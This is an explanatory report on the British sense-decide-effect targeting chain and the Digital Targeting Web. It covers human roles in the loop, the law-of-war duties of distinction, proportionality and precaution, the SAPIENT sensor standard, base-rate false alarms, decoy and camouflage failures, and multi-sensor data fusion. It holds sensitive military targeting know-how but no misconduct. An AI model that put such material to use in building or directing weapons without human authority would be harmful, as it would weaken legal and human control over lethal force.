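# The sense-decide-effect chain in military AI and the place of the human decision-maker

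## What the sense-decide-effect chain is and where it comes from

Sense-decide-effect is British military shorthand for how information about an enemy turns into action against it. A sensor finds something, a decider chooses a response, and an effector carries it out. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the phrase mainly to organise research and procurement. It is not a formal theory, and it builds on older, more detailed schemes that armed forces still follow when they select and attack targets. Engineers are now putting artificial intelligence into every step, which raises the question of how far software should help or replace the person who decides.

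POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, gives a hypothetical example of the chain. A ground-based surveillance radar detects what may be an enemy tank. The report travels over digital networks to a commander, who learns from the system that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position. The system then matches the tank to the best weapon nearby, which could be artillery, an armed drone or a friendly tank. POST ends the example there, without saying who gives the order to fire.

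A sensor is anything that detects, such as a radar, a satellite, a drone's camera, or a soldier with binoculars. The decider works out what the sensors have found and chooses what to do about it. The decider may be one officer, a headquarters staff, or people working with software. An effector acts on the decision. Most effectors are weapons, but jammers that block enemy radio and cyber tools that disable networks also count. *Building the Digital Targeting Web*, from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl, includes lasers and electromagnetic weapons among its examples. The word "effect" is deliberately broad because a commander may want only to blind an enemy radar for an hour.

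The British Army's *Project Convergence 22* (2022), an explainer for an exercise in California, gives a fuller example. Hidden soldiers, or a Watchkeeper surveillance drone, spot what they take to be a lone tank. If the tank is firing on friendly troops, the soldiers may have delegated authority to destroy it themselves with a Javelin anti-tank missile. If there is more time, they report to headquarters, where staff combine the sighting with other reports. Someone there has to judge whether the tank is worth attacking. Left alone, it might lead the army to other enemy positions, or there might be four more dangerous targets a kilometre away. If headquarters decides to attack, it orders a rocket launcher to fire, and the soldiers who first saw the tank may go back to check the damage.

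Sensing, deciding and effecting are therefore jobs, and one person can do several of them. The soldiers with the Javelin do all three within a few metres of each other. In the slower version, different people do the jobs in different places, and most of the delay comes from passing information between them.

### Where the wording comes from

British forces were using the phrase by 2022. Dstl's press release about the same exercise, *UK scientists support British Army in US experiment in California*, gave the aim as "any sensor, right decider and best effector" and reported that one nation's deciders had been able to engage targets that other nations' sensors had observed. *Massing all combat power at one time* (Heininger, 2022), written for the US Army about the exercise, used the phrase "sensor to shooter", which leaves out the decider. The British wording includes the decider but does not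 guarantee that deciding is a separate step. The British Army also described an experiment in which an F-35 fighter would communicate with the rocket launcher and skip the headquarters.

The verb form appears in procurement. The Ministry of Defence gave early notice of a plan to buy decision software in May 2025, in *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAfD) Open Framework* (2025), and issued the tender in August, in *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* (2025). In both notices it described the purchase as covering the "Decide" element of a "target acquisition cycle (Sense-Decide-Effect)", and as the main way of delivering Project Asgard, the army's programme for finding and striking targets faster. It estimated the value at £180 million before VAT, over four years with two optional extra years. Companies admitted to the framework compete for each piece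 of work, and none is guaranteed any of the money. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) counted 26 companies on the list that the ministry announced in January 2026.

The government published the Strategic Defence Review, a ten-year plan for the armed forces, on 2 June 2025, between those two notices. The Review called for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, deciders and effectors. It added a fourth element, a shared system that gathers information and distributes it, which the defence publication Janes quoted as a "common data fabric".

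### The older schemes underneath

The best-known ancestor of the chain is the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in the Korean War, developed in the 1970s. Boyd first argued that a pilot in a dogfight who gets through the loop faster than his opponent can act before the opponent has caught up with events. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces the idea into US Army and Marine Corps doctrine in the 1980s, and then into the "network-centric warfare" of the 1990s. Advocates of network-centric warfare wanted to link sensors and weapons by computer so that whole forces could move through the loop faster.

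Raska also stresses that Boyd came to see orientation as the most important part of the loop, a point that enthusiasts for speed tend to overlook. Orientation is how a person makes sense of what they observe, using culture, training, experience and fresh analysis. Boyd held that the real advantage came from disrupting the opponent's orientation, which speed alone would not do. If he was right, a force that observes and acts quickly on a mistaken picture gains nothing and may make its mistakes sooner.

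A second scheme, which soldiers often call the "kill chain", has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means detecting a possible target, fixing means establishing what and where it is, and tracking means keeping it in view. Targeting covers choosing a weapon, checking the rules and getting approval. Engaging means attacking, and assessing means looking at what the attack did. The scheme is still in daily use. *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Defence's catalogue of problems it wants industry to solve, includes a request for software to assist target development through these six steps.

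NATO's joint targeting cycle is the formal procedure, and POST notes that the UK's armed forces use it. It has six phases:

1. The commander sets the objectives and gives guidance on how to reach them.
2. Staff develop targets, which means identifying people, places or equipment whose loss would serve those objectives, and checking that an attack would be lawful.
3. Staff analyse capabilities, matching each target to the means that could affect it.
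4. The commander decides, and assigns forces.
5. Those forces plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed into the next round.

All of these schemes fit the three British words only roughly.

| Scheme | Sense | Decide | Effect | No clear place in the three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd's loop | Observe | Decide | Act | Orient |
| Kill chain | Find, fix, track | Target | Engage | Assess |
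| NATO joint targeting cycle | Part of target development | Rest of target development; capabilities analysis; commander's decision and assignment of forces | Mission planning and execution | Commander's objectives and guidance; assessment |
| Ministry of Defence's longer list (2026) | Sense | Decide | Act | Understand, assess |

The shorthand in the last column can mislead. The first difficulty is understanding, which British usage includes in "decide" because the decider is supposed to analyse the sensors' reports as well as choose a response. The 2025 software tender shows how much the word covers. The Ministry of Defence divided the purchase into data integration, machine-learning "accelerators", applications, computing equipment for use near the front, and expert services. Most of that is for collecting and making sense of data, and relatively little concerns the choice to attack. A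 company can therefore sell "Decide" software that makes no decisions, though the software can still heavily influence the officer's decision because it determines what the officer sees.

The three-word chain also leaves out aims. It begins when a sensor detects something, whereas NATO's cycle begins with a commander saying what the fighting is meant to achieve. In the army's example, the officer has to consider whether to spare the tank and follow it. No sensor data can settle this, because the answer depends on what the commander wants.

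Assessment comes next. Without it, nobody learns whether the rockets destroyed the tank, or whether it was a tank in the first place. A force that skips this step can keep repeating an error as fast as its network allows.

Officials know that the three-word chain leaves out steps. In the 2026 catalogue, the Ministry of Defence wrote that British forces must "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess" faster than their adversaries. The three-word version is harmless as a label on a budget line unless someone takes it for a full account of the work.

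### From a chain to a web

In a chain, each sensor sends information to its own headquarters, which commands its own weapons. In a web, any sensor can pass information to any suitable decider, who can call on any suitable effector. Suppose a force has ten sensors, three headquarters and ten weapons. Arranged as ten separate chains, it has ten routes from detection to attack. If every sensor can reach every headquarters, and every headquarters can reach every weapon, it has 300. Any single strike still follows one route, from a sensor through a decider to an effector, but the force has more routes to choose from and may still have a usable one if the enemy destroys a link.

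POST also gives an example of this. A Royal Navy ship detects drones flying towards a British base on an island. It shoots down some and misses others. In a simple chain, the ship's data would go only to the navy's guns, but here it also goes automatically to a nearby headquarters. People there confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to deal with the remaining drones. Troops at the base receive the same data and prepare their own air defences.

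Information can also flow back to the sensors. Dstl has developed Reactive ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), in which software creates and allocates new sensor tasks as targets appear or sensors become free. In the tank example, the radar's detection leads to a task for the drone, a process specialists call cross-cueing.

The extra routes require someone to settle which headquarters has authority over a given target, which weapon is free, and who may see data from an ally's satellite. The networks must also use common formats and keep working while an enemy jams them. Most of the problems in the Ministry of Defence's catalogue are of this kind: separate systems that cannot exchange data, security rules that differ between sources, and too little bandwidth at the front.

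### The Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web is the UK's attempt to build such a system across land, sea, air, space and cyber operations. The ministry announced it in May 2025, just before the Strategic Defence Review. The government accepted the review's timetable, which sets 2026 for a minimum viable product (the first version that works well enough to use) and 2027 for the web itself. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command is responsible for the military outcome, and the National Armaments Director Group, which runs procurement, for the technical delivery.

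Britain's Digital Targeting Web has a deadline but no defined end state. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, a 2025 commentary by Noah Sylvia and Laurence Thomson for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, calls it "neither a project nor a programme". It is an umbrella over targeting systems that the army, navy and air force mostly own already. According to the commentary, the open-ended design lets the ministry keep adding tools as technology changes, but leaves no way to say how well the effort has gone, beyond calling the forces more integrated than before. Sylvia and Thomson also doubt that Cyber and Specialist Operations Command has enough power to make the services cooperate.

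Sources disagree about how much of the funding for the web is new. The 2025 announcements promised more than £1 billion. The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June 2026, gives a figure of £1.8 billion. It also allots £7.5 billion over the four financial years to 2029/30 to the web and the Digital Backbone together. The Backbone is the ministry's general programme of networks, data centres and cloud services. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, reported the £1.8 billion as additional. *DefTech and the DIP*, from the technology trade body techUK, counts only £740 million as new, on top of the earlier £1 billion. Those two sums come to £1.74 billion, close to the plan's figure, so techUK's reading looks better, and most of the £1.8 billion had probably been announced already. techUK's other figures need some care, however, because it puts the Backbone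 at £1.8 billion, whereas a minister gave £5.5 billion in a written answer of July 2026 (UK Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2026).

According to Rozouvan, the £740 million will pay for connecting sensors, deciders and effectors, including software for targeting and image analysis, a cloud system for secret data, and navigation and timing equipment. The Ministry of Defence expects to spend at least £17 billion more on the Backbone and the web between 2030 and 2035. These are still plans, and the ministry now files them under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so a later government has to carry them out.

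Parts of the web exist, and British forces have tried them. The UK Commando Force tested a first version in Norway, and soldiers used the web as part of Asgard during Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026. In March 2026 Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin, a director at Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, promised Janes an "incremental uplift" by the end of the year. The government had called this a minimum viable product. Sylvia's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by RUSI in November 2026, is the latest outside assessment. It found strong foundations and remaining gaps, and asked for much of what he had wanted a year earlier: more authority for the web's leaders, clearer funding and published technical standards. It also called for exercises large enough to test whether the connections hold. The 2025 commentary had suggested NATO's Steadfast Defender exercise in 2027 as a suitable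 test.

### Planned and short-notice targeting

Armed forces distinguish two kinds of targeting by the time available. In planned, or "deliberate", targeting, staff work on known targets such as bridges or headquarters, often for days or longer, and list each with a weapon and a time of attack. In short-notice, or "dynamic", targeting, they deal with targets that turn up during operations or that they could not plan for in time, such as the suspected tank. Short-notice targeting follows the steps of the kill chain within the fifth phase of NATO's cycle, so it still depends on objectives that a commander set earlier.

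Much public talk about speed brings to mind the short-notice kind. In 2025, Sylvia and Thomson thought the web's builders were concentrating on the planned kind, and they hoped better planning tools would force the services to share data.

### The person and the machine

Three phrases describe a person's role in an automated step. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take the next step, such as firing a launcher, until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody has a chance to intervene.

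The phrases apply to individual steps, so different phrases can describe different parts of a single system. A radar may alert a drone automatically while an officer still decides whether to fire. A shorter chain also does not always have fewer people in the part that matters. When the army experimented with passing targets from an F-35 to a rocket launcher, it removed the headquarters from the route, but the aircraft has a pilot and the launcher has a crew.

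A related distinction is between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. POST describes the Digital Targeting Web as decision support. British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The two kinds of system may differ little in their software. In one hypothetical case from the Ministry of Defence, an algorithm ranks targets by risk and officers check its output. If engineers connected that algorithm, unchanged, directly to a launcher, it would be part of an autonomous weapon.

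### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. POST observes that no international law explicitly mentions the use of AI in war. The general duties of humanitarian law still apply, whatever tools an attacker uses, and three of them matter at every point in the chain.

Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. If in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The word "suspected" in POST's example therefore matters legally as well as technically.

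Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A tank beside an occupied block of flats is still a military target, but someone has to weigh the advantage of destroying it against the expected harm to the residents, and the law gives no formula for doing so.

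Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to verify the target and to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This duty continues after the decision to strike, so an attacker needs a way to get late information to whoever can still call the weapon off.

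## How sensors with AI turn raw signals into detections

Before a radar can report a tank, software has to work out that some of the radar's echoes came from one object, that the object is a vehicle, and that the vehicle is probably a tank. Engineers call this automatic target recognition. It produces a short report with a position, a label and a confidence score, and everyone further along the chain relies on that report.

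### What each sensor measures

A radar transmits radio waves and times the echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object, and the direction of the echo gives its bearing. If the object is moving towards or away from the radar, the echo's frequency shifts, and the size of the shift gives the object's speed along that line. Radar works at night and through cloud, but a small drone and a large bird can return similar echoes.

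Cameras record visible light and usually give the most detail for telling kinds of object apart, if the light is good and the view is clear. A single camera gives an object's direction but not its distance, which software has to estimate from clues such as apparent size. Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, so they work in the dark.

Radio-frequency receivers pick up signals from other sources, such as the link between a drone and its pilot, and measure their strength and frequency without transmitting anything themselves. If the pilot steers the drone through a fibre-optic cable, there is no radio control signal to detect. Acoustic sensors are microphones that pick up the recognisable pattern of tones made by a drone's motors and propellers, but the sound fades with distance, and wind or traffic can mask it.

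### From signal to label

Software first separates possible objects from the background, usually by ignoring any signal below a set strength. Newman and Mitzel (2024), writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, explain that engineers tend to set this threshold high in each sensor to limit false alarms and the amount of data to process. A high threshold also lowers the chance of detecting faint targets, and a target whose signal is faint at every sensor may go unreported.

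A classifier then labels what remains. Developers train it on examples that people have already labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. For each new signal, it computes a score for every class in its training data and normally assigns the class with the highest score.

Thomas, Marshall and colleagues, in *Towards Sensor Modular Autonomy for Persistent Land Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)* (2016), describe a thermal camera from Durham University that detects people. Its software summarises part of the image by the directions of the edges in it. A support vector machine, a method that learns from labelled examples, uses that summary to estimate the person's posture. The software combines posture with the normal range of human height to work out where the person is. It then follows the person from frame to frame and scores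 behaviours such as walking, crawling and climbing. Most newer systems use neural networks, which learn what features to look for from the examples, so engineers don't have to choose them.

### What the confidence score means

*SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) defines detection confidence as the probability, from 0 to 1, that a sensor has detected a real object. Each possible label has a separate confidence, so a sensor can report high confidence that an object is there but low confidence in what it is. In the document's sample report, the detection has a confidence of 0.99 and the label "Air Vehicle" has a confidence of 1.

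A classifier's raw scores often only rank the possible labels and are not probabilities. When Thomas and colleagues demonstrated their sensors, one radar scored a pedestrian at 0.9 as a pedestrian and −1.0 as a vehicle. It scored a vehicle at 1.0 as a vehicle and 0.2 as a pedestrian. These scores cannot be probabilities, because one is negative and the vehicle's two scores add up to 1.2, while the probabilities of mutually exclusive labels cannot total more than 1.

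Developers calibrate scores to turn them into probabilities. They collect many cases with a score near 0.9, check how often the label was right, and adjust the scale until a score of 0.9 means the label is right about nine times in ten. The calibration holds only while the mix of objects and conditions stays much the same as in those cases.

Even a well-calibrated score gives only the probability that an object belongs to a given class. A detection of "tank, 0.95" does not show whose tank it is, whether the crew is surrendering, or who is standing beside it. The list of classes in the 2023 document separates military from commercial vehicles, but a military vehicle can belong to either side.

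### SAPIENT's nodes, messages and tasks

SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology) is a British open standard for connecting sensors that do their own recognition. Work on it began in 2013, with funding from Dstl and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The British Standards Institution has published it since July 2023 as BSI Flex 335, which anyone can download free. The standard defines the messages devices exchange but not how the devices work internally, so manufacturers can keep their recognition software secret.

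Edge nodes, the devices at the edge of the network, are mostly sensors with their own processors, but they can also be effectors such as jammers. A fusion node combines their reports into one picture, raises alerts and assigns tasks to the sensors. Dstl's *New milestone as BSI publishes updated SAPIENT standard* (2024) explains that version 2.0 of the standard lets fusion nodes form a hierarchy like a military chain of command and lets edge nodes sit on moving vehicles.

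Marshall and colleagues set out five main messages in the document that BSI Flex 335 has since replaced.

| Message | Sender | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Edge node, on connecting | What it can detect, its expected errors, the tasks it can accept |
| Status report | Edge node, ideally at least once a minute | Whether it is working, where it is looking, what blocks its view |
| Detection report | Edge node or fusion node | Time and position, with optional confidence, class, behaviour and speed |
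| Alert | Edge node or fusion node | An event that may need a response |
| Task | Fusion node | An area to search, a type of object to look for, or a command |

Status reports let the fusion node distinguish a working sensor that has detected nothing from one that has failed. The tasks the node sends to sensors are deliberately general. For example, if a radar reports movement by a fence, the node sends a camera a "look at" task with the coordinates, and the camera interrupts its scan and sets its own zoom. The camera replies with a detection or "Nothing found", then resumes scanning. The node can also request a snapshot, or tell a sensor with too many false alarms to adjust its threshold. A sensor that cannot carry out a task sends back a refusal with the reason.

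The same format controls effectors. A "start" command makes a sensor begin reporting or a jammer begin jamming. Marshall and colleagues expected the fusion software to generate most tasks by itself, but they let an operator override it where "a man-in-the-loop may be necessary", such as when controlling an effector. Their document therefore allows for human approval but doesn't require it, so whoever builds and runs a particular system decides whether to include it.

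Sending summaries instead of video uses far less bandwidth, and the change to a compact binary format in 2023 made the messages about 60% smaller. Sending summaries also means that a person reviewing an alert normally sees the sensor's conclusion, and sees the underlying image only if the fusion node requests it.

New kinds of sensor can join a SAPIENT network without a redesign. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) describes an adapter that translates drone tracks from a mobile-phone network into SAPIENT messages, though its test network was simulated.

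### The base-protection demonstration

Dstl and its partners demonstrated the idea in September 2015 with real sensors and people playing intruders. They surrounded a fenced area with three thermal cameras, four radars, four laser scanners and two steerable cameras. Inside the fence, shipping containers blocked part of each steerable camera's view.

The team ran three scenarios, each harder than the last. The first included harmless traffic and one simple intrusion. The second tested how the sensors managed themselves, with a camera following a person on foot and a laser scanner switching mode to examine a dropped object.

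In the third, intruders attacked both sides of the site at once and disabled a radar, a laser scanner and a thermal camera. All three devices reported tampering, so the fusion software could calculate that one side of the fence was no longer covered. It turned a steerable camera and another radar towards the gap. It occasionally turned them back to the site entrance, after estimating that the risk of briefly leaving the fence unwatched was acceptable. Dstl's December 2015 press release, *Plug and play autonomous sensors*, listed cueing, fusion, tasking, handing targets from one sensor to another and compensating for lost sensors, "all without human control".

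Thomas and colleagues state that they neither sought nor gathered performance metrics that day, so the demonstration did not establish how accurately the system did these things. They also gave the sensors far more overlap than a real site would have. Thomas (2022), in *SAPIENT for Multi-Object Tracking and Decentralised Processing*, later rated the demonstration at technology readiness level 4 to 5, on a scale where 9 means proven in operation. The demonstrations showed that the parts could work together, but sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard*, a promotional article of June 2026, makes the much larger claim that they "comprehensively validated" the system's ability to work without constant human control.

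The confidence threshold at which a sensor reports a detection affects accuracy. Designers commonly set it at 50%, but in the 2015 design some of these sensors used 20%. The fusion software could then keep a weak detection that another sensor supported and suppress one that no other sensor confirmed.

### What the operator stops doing

In a conventional control room, operators watch raw video and radar plots, spot intruders, judge whether they are threats, and decide where to point the cameras next. With SAPIENT, software watches the feeds, does an initial sort of possible threats, and points the cameras. Operators still define which areas and threats matter, and they respond to a ranked list of alerts.

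The argument for relieving people of watching screens rests on what psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Thomas and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that after 20 to 30 minutes of continuous work, people start to notice suspicious events more slowly or miss them. The decrement is worse when each person has to watch more screens, follow several sources of information at once, or use displays that are hard to read, such as radar plots.

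Psychologists disagree about why people lose attention when watching for rare events. Some think that staying ready takes constant effort, which tires people, while others think the work is so monotonous that attention wanders. Under either explanation, a guard watching an empty fence would become less reliable. Software does not tire, but it can repeat the same error thousands of times, and the operator's new job is to deal with its alarms.

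### Counter-drone defence and NATO

SAPIENT is most widely used for defence against drones. The Ministry of Defence has made it the standard for British counter-drone equipment, in 2019 according to sUAS News. According to Dstl's *Security breach averted*, equipment using the standard helped Dutch forces intercept "numerous" unauthorised drones at the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025. Dstl did not report the number of drones, misses or false alarms.

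Reports differ on whether NATO has adopted SAPIENT. In August 2026, Military Embedded Systems' *Radar-processing software used in counter-UAS exercise supports NATO open standard*, based on a company's announcement, called it "adopted by NATO". The British government's guidance, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, says only that NATO "will be adopting" it as the basis of a standardisation recommendation, which members need not follow. In October 2026, Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems* described it as still going through a process that takes years.

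The recommendation already has a number, 4869, and NATO's communications agency tests products against it. According to a company press release, Autonomy Global's *Airwayz Overwatch Leads Team Bravo at NATO TIE26* (2026), the agency certified one command system after it connected with 31 fusion nodes and 15 edge nodes. NATO is therefore using SAPIENT in practice, though it has probably not finished formally adopting it.

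The figures from NATO's trials mostly count connections, but a connected radar can still mistake birds for drones. Eurasia Review reports that earlier trials linked more than 70 systems. Older government guidance, preserved in govdiff's *SAPIENT autonomous sensor system* (2024), instead gives more than 70 connections between sensors and command systems. Thomas listed only 24 systems at the 2021 exercise, so the figure probably refers to connections.

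### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an army searches an area with 10,000 vehicles, 50 of them missile launchers. Its classifier flags 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47.5 | 199 | 246.5 |
| Not flagged | 2.5 | 9,751 | 9,753.5 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 47.5 of the 246.5 alarms, or 19%, are right. The classifier is good, but the other vehicles outnumber the launchers by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the launchers do. Statisticians call the share of launchers among all the vehicles the base rate. If half the vehicles were launchers, as they might be at a missile depot, 98% of the same classifier's alarms would be right.

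Overall accuracy hides the problem. This classifier labels 98% of all vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 99.5% correctly and miss every launcher.

Base rates also distort confidence scores. Suppose developers calibrated the classifier on a test set in which half the vehicles were launchers. In that set, a score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1 that the vehicle is a launcher. In the search area, only one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, so the starting odds are 1 to 199. Multiplying the two gives odds of 49 to 199, a probability of about 20%, so an officer who took a score of 0.98 as near-certainty would be wrong about four times in five.

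Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the system would usually miss more launchers. Checking every flagged vehicle with a second sensor can work better. If the second sensor had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 45 launchers and four other vehicles would remain flagged, so 92% of the remaining alarms would be right. In practice, mistakes are seldom independent, because the conditions that cause one sensor to make an error may also affect the other.

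### How recognition fails

Decoys are a clear example of how different sensors can lead to the same mistake. A classifier learns how a launcher appears to a sensor, and an inflatable copy can have the same outline. A heater can give the copy a similar thermal image, and metal reflectors can give it a similar radar return. The classifier may then give the decoy a high score.

Camouflage causes the opposite error, a missed target. Thomas and colleagues expected thermal cameras to find camouflaged people and considered laser scanners largely immune to camouflage. These were claims about the designs. The longer-range scanner was reliable only to about 30 metres, which is too short for an army searching for launchers many kilometres away.

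Rain, fog and poor light weaken the signal or add clutter to it. A SAPIENT sensor can report that rain has degraded its performance, or that the light is too poor for its task, but only if it can detect the problem. Even the people running a test cannot always tell what is degrading the sensors. IMA (2025), the abstract booklet of a British conference on mathematics in defence, describes a live radar trial with small boats in which an unknown source of interference periodically raised every sensor's false-alarm rate.

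Unfamiliar settings are harder to guard against, because an object can differ from anything in the training data even when the signal is clear. For their steerable cameras, Thomas and colleagues adapted software originally developed to help drivers avoid pedestrians. People near roads are mostly upright, but an intruder may crawl. The team optimised the software and added a check that each detected object was a plausible size for a person.

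Training data also becomes outdated as an enemy changes equipment. Shephard's *Armed forces race to keep counter-UAS defences up to date* reports that rapid changes in autonomous drones are pushing developers to combine sensors and improve the alerts soldiers receive. A classifier trained on last year's drones can still score highly on last year's test while missing newer drones.

Recent test results therefore need careful reading. *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a preprint on recognising drones by radio, sound and camera, bases its camera test on VisDrone, a public collection of photographs taken from drones, mostly of people and vehicles on the ground. A good score on it is weak evidence that a camera can spot a drone in the sky. The researchers planned to use simulated data to test their software for judging a drone's intent.

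They had also planned to check that a good result was not luck by using five-fold cross-validation, training a model five times and testing it each time on a different fifth of the data. They dropped this for the real data because a single training run took 15 to 30 hours on their computer. An army deciding how far to trust a classifier would need results from its own sensors, in the places where it expects to fight, against an opponent trying to fool them.

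## How detections from many sensors are fused into one picture

An army that watches a road with a radar, a drone and a satellite may receive three reports that could describe one vehicle or three. Data fusion combines such reports into one estimate of what is where. Its main product is the track, a continually updated estimate of one object's position, movement and identity. Each track usually appears as a single symbol on a commander's screen.

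Fusion helps most when sensors have different weaknesses. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a radar, which measures distance well but direction less well, and a camera, which does the reverse. Together they can locate an object accurately in both distance and direction.

### The levels of fusion

Engineers usually describe fusion with a model drawn up in the late 1980s by a working group of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research body. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) calls this model the de facto standard. The model divides fusion into levels by what the software estimates.

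| Level | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signal | A group of radar echoes stands out from the background |
| 1 | Object | A missile launcher is 1,024 m away and moving north |
| 2 | Situation | The launcher belongs to a battery with a radar and a command vehicle |
| 3 | Threat, or impact | The battery is preparing to fire at an airfield |
| 4 | Process refinement | The army's own radar has drifted out of alignment, so a drone should look again |

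Later versions of the JDL model add a Level 5 for the people who use the system. In *Evolution of the JDL Model*, Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023) claim little authority for the model ("We made it up") and warn readers not to treat the level numbers as a fixed sequence. For example, knowing that a battery normally includes a command vehicle (Level 2) can help software identify an unclear truck beside a launcher (Level 1).

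Levels 0 and 1 are mature. They have standard equations, and engineers can check the results by putting a satellite-navigation receiver on a test vehicle and comparing its position with the track. Parts of Level 4 also work, such as sending a camera to check a radar report. Levels 2 and 3 are much harder to test. Steinberg, in a separate paper on situation and threat assessment, places the analysis of how an enemy force is organised at Level 2 and the prediction of its courses of action at Level 3. No instrument can record an enemy commander's intentions to compare with the prediction. *Research Directions in Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) observed that the emphasis of fusion research had shifted to the higher levels, which is weak evidence that the lower ones were more settled.

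An enemy also has more room to interfere at the higher levels of fusion. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) discusses RAID, a system for estimating the enemy's situation and likely actions in a ground battle. An enemy that hides some units and displays false ones can lead such a system to a wrong conclusion and partly predict what that conclusion will be.

### Putting reports on one map and one clock

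Before software can compare two reports, it has to express them in the same coordinates, a step called registration. A radar reports distance and direction from itself, so the software needs to know where the radar stands and which way it points. If the assumed heading is wrong by one degree, a vehicle 1,000 m away appears about 17 m to one side of its true position, and one 10 km away appears about 175 m off. More reports from the same radar do not reduce this error, because they all share it.

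Registration also needs maintenance. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, temperature changes, wear and firmware updates can shift a sensor's calibration. Engineers can allow for this by setting the software to treat the sensor as less precise. They can also have the software estimate the misalignment as an extra unknown, but this requires an independent reference, such as a landmark at a known position.

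Reporting delays cause similar problems. In one of the textbook's examples, a radar takes a measurement at 1.000 seconds and the report arrives at 1.030 seconds. The software should apply the report to the time of measurement. For a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, ignoring the 0.03-second delay would cause a position error of only 60 cm, but ignoring a five-second delay on a congested military network would cause an error of 100 m.

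The software keeps a short history of its estimates so that it can use reports that arrive late. It goes back to the time of the measurement, inserts the report, and recalculates the estimates that followed. The textbook describes a one-second history for satellite-navigation fixes that sometimes arrive 0.3 seconds late. If a report is older than the history, the software can discard it or use it with a larger stated error.

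Fusing detections depends on the sensors' clocks agreeing. The Ministry of Defence says that keeping a common time reference across the Digital Targeting Web is one of its unsolved problems for front-line units. Many systems get both their time and their position from satellite navigation, so jamming can disrupt the alignment of both at once.

### Deciding which reports belong together

The software must next work out which reports describe the same object, a step called data association. Suppose a radar detects a vehicle at 1,000 m with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 20 m, and a drone detects a vehicle at 1,030 m with a standard deviation of 10 m. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the radar's reports fall within 20 m of the vehicle's true position.

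A gap of 30 m is not surprising for two sensors with errors of this size. Software tests this by dividing the squared gap by the sum of the squared standard deviations:

30² / (20² + 10²) = 900 / 500 = 1.8

The software then compares the result with a limit, or gate. Designers often set the gate so that 95% of genuine matches pass, which for a single distance means a limit of 3.84. The radar and drone reports therefore pass. A gap of 60 m would have given 7.2, and the software would normally have started a second track.

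Passing the gate shows only that the reports could describe one vehicle. Two tanks parked 30 m apart could produce the same pair of reports. If the software merges those reports, the commander sees one tank where there are two. If it treats two reports of one tank as two tanks, the commander sees a tank that does not exist.

The choice becomes harder when several tracks could match several reports. Suppose the software expects two tanks at the 0 m and 10 m marks on a road, and new reports arrive from 6 m and 16 m. The report at 6 m is closer to the tank expected at 10 m. If the software makes that match first, it must pair the other tank with the report at 16 m, a jump of 16 m. The global nearest neighbour method instead compares complete sets of pairings. Here it pairs each tank with the report 6 m ahead of its expected position, since both tanks have probably moved 6 m farther than expected.

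Global nearest neighbour still commits to one set of matches. Joint probabilistic data association instead updates each track with a weighted mixture of every feasible match, including the possibility that the sensor missed the object, as *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) explains. Suppose the software expects a vehicle at 1,000 m. It gives a report at 1,020 m a 60% chance of being the right one, a report at 980 m a 30% chance, and a missed detection a 10% chance. The weighted correction is 0.6 × 20 − 0.3 × 20, or 6 m, before the software allows for the sensor's own error. This avoids relying on a single report, but if vehicles stay close together, their tracks can drift into each other.

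Multiple hypothesis tracking postpones the choice of which report belongs to which track. The software keeps several possible histories and drops the unlikely ones as more reports arrive. But five tracks and five reports allow 120 one-to-one pairings, and three such rounds of reports allow more than 1.7 million sequences of pairings. The software therefore has to discard most histories early, and it may discard the true one.

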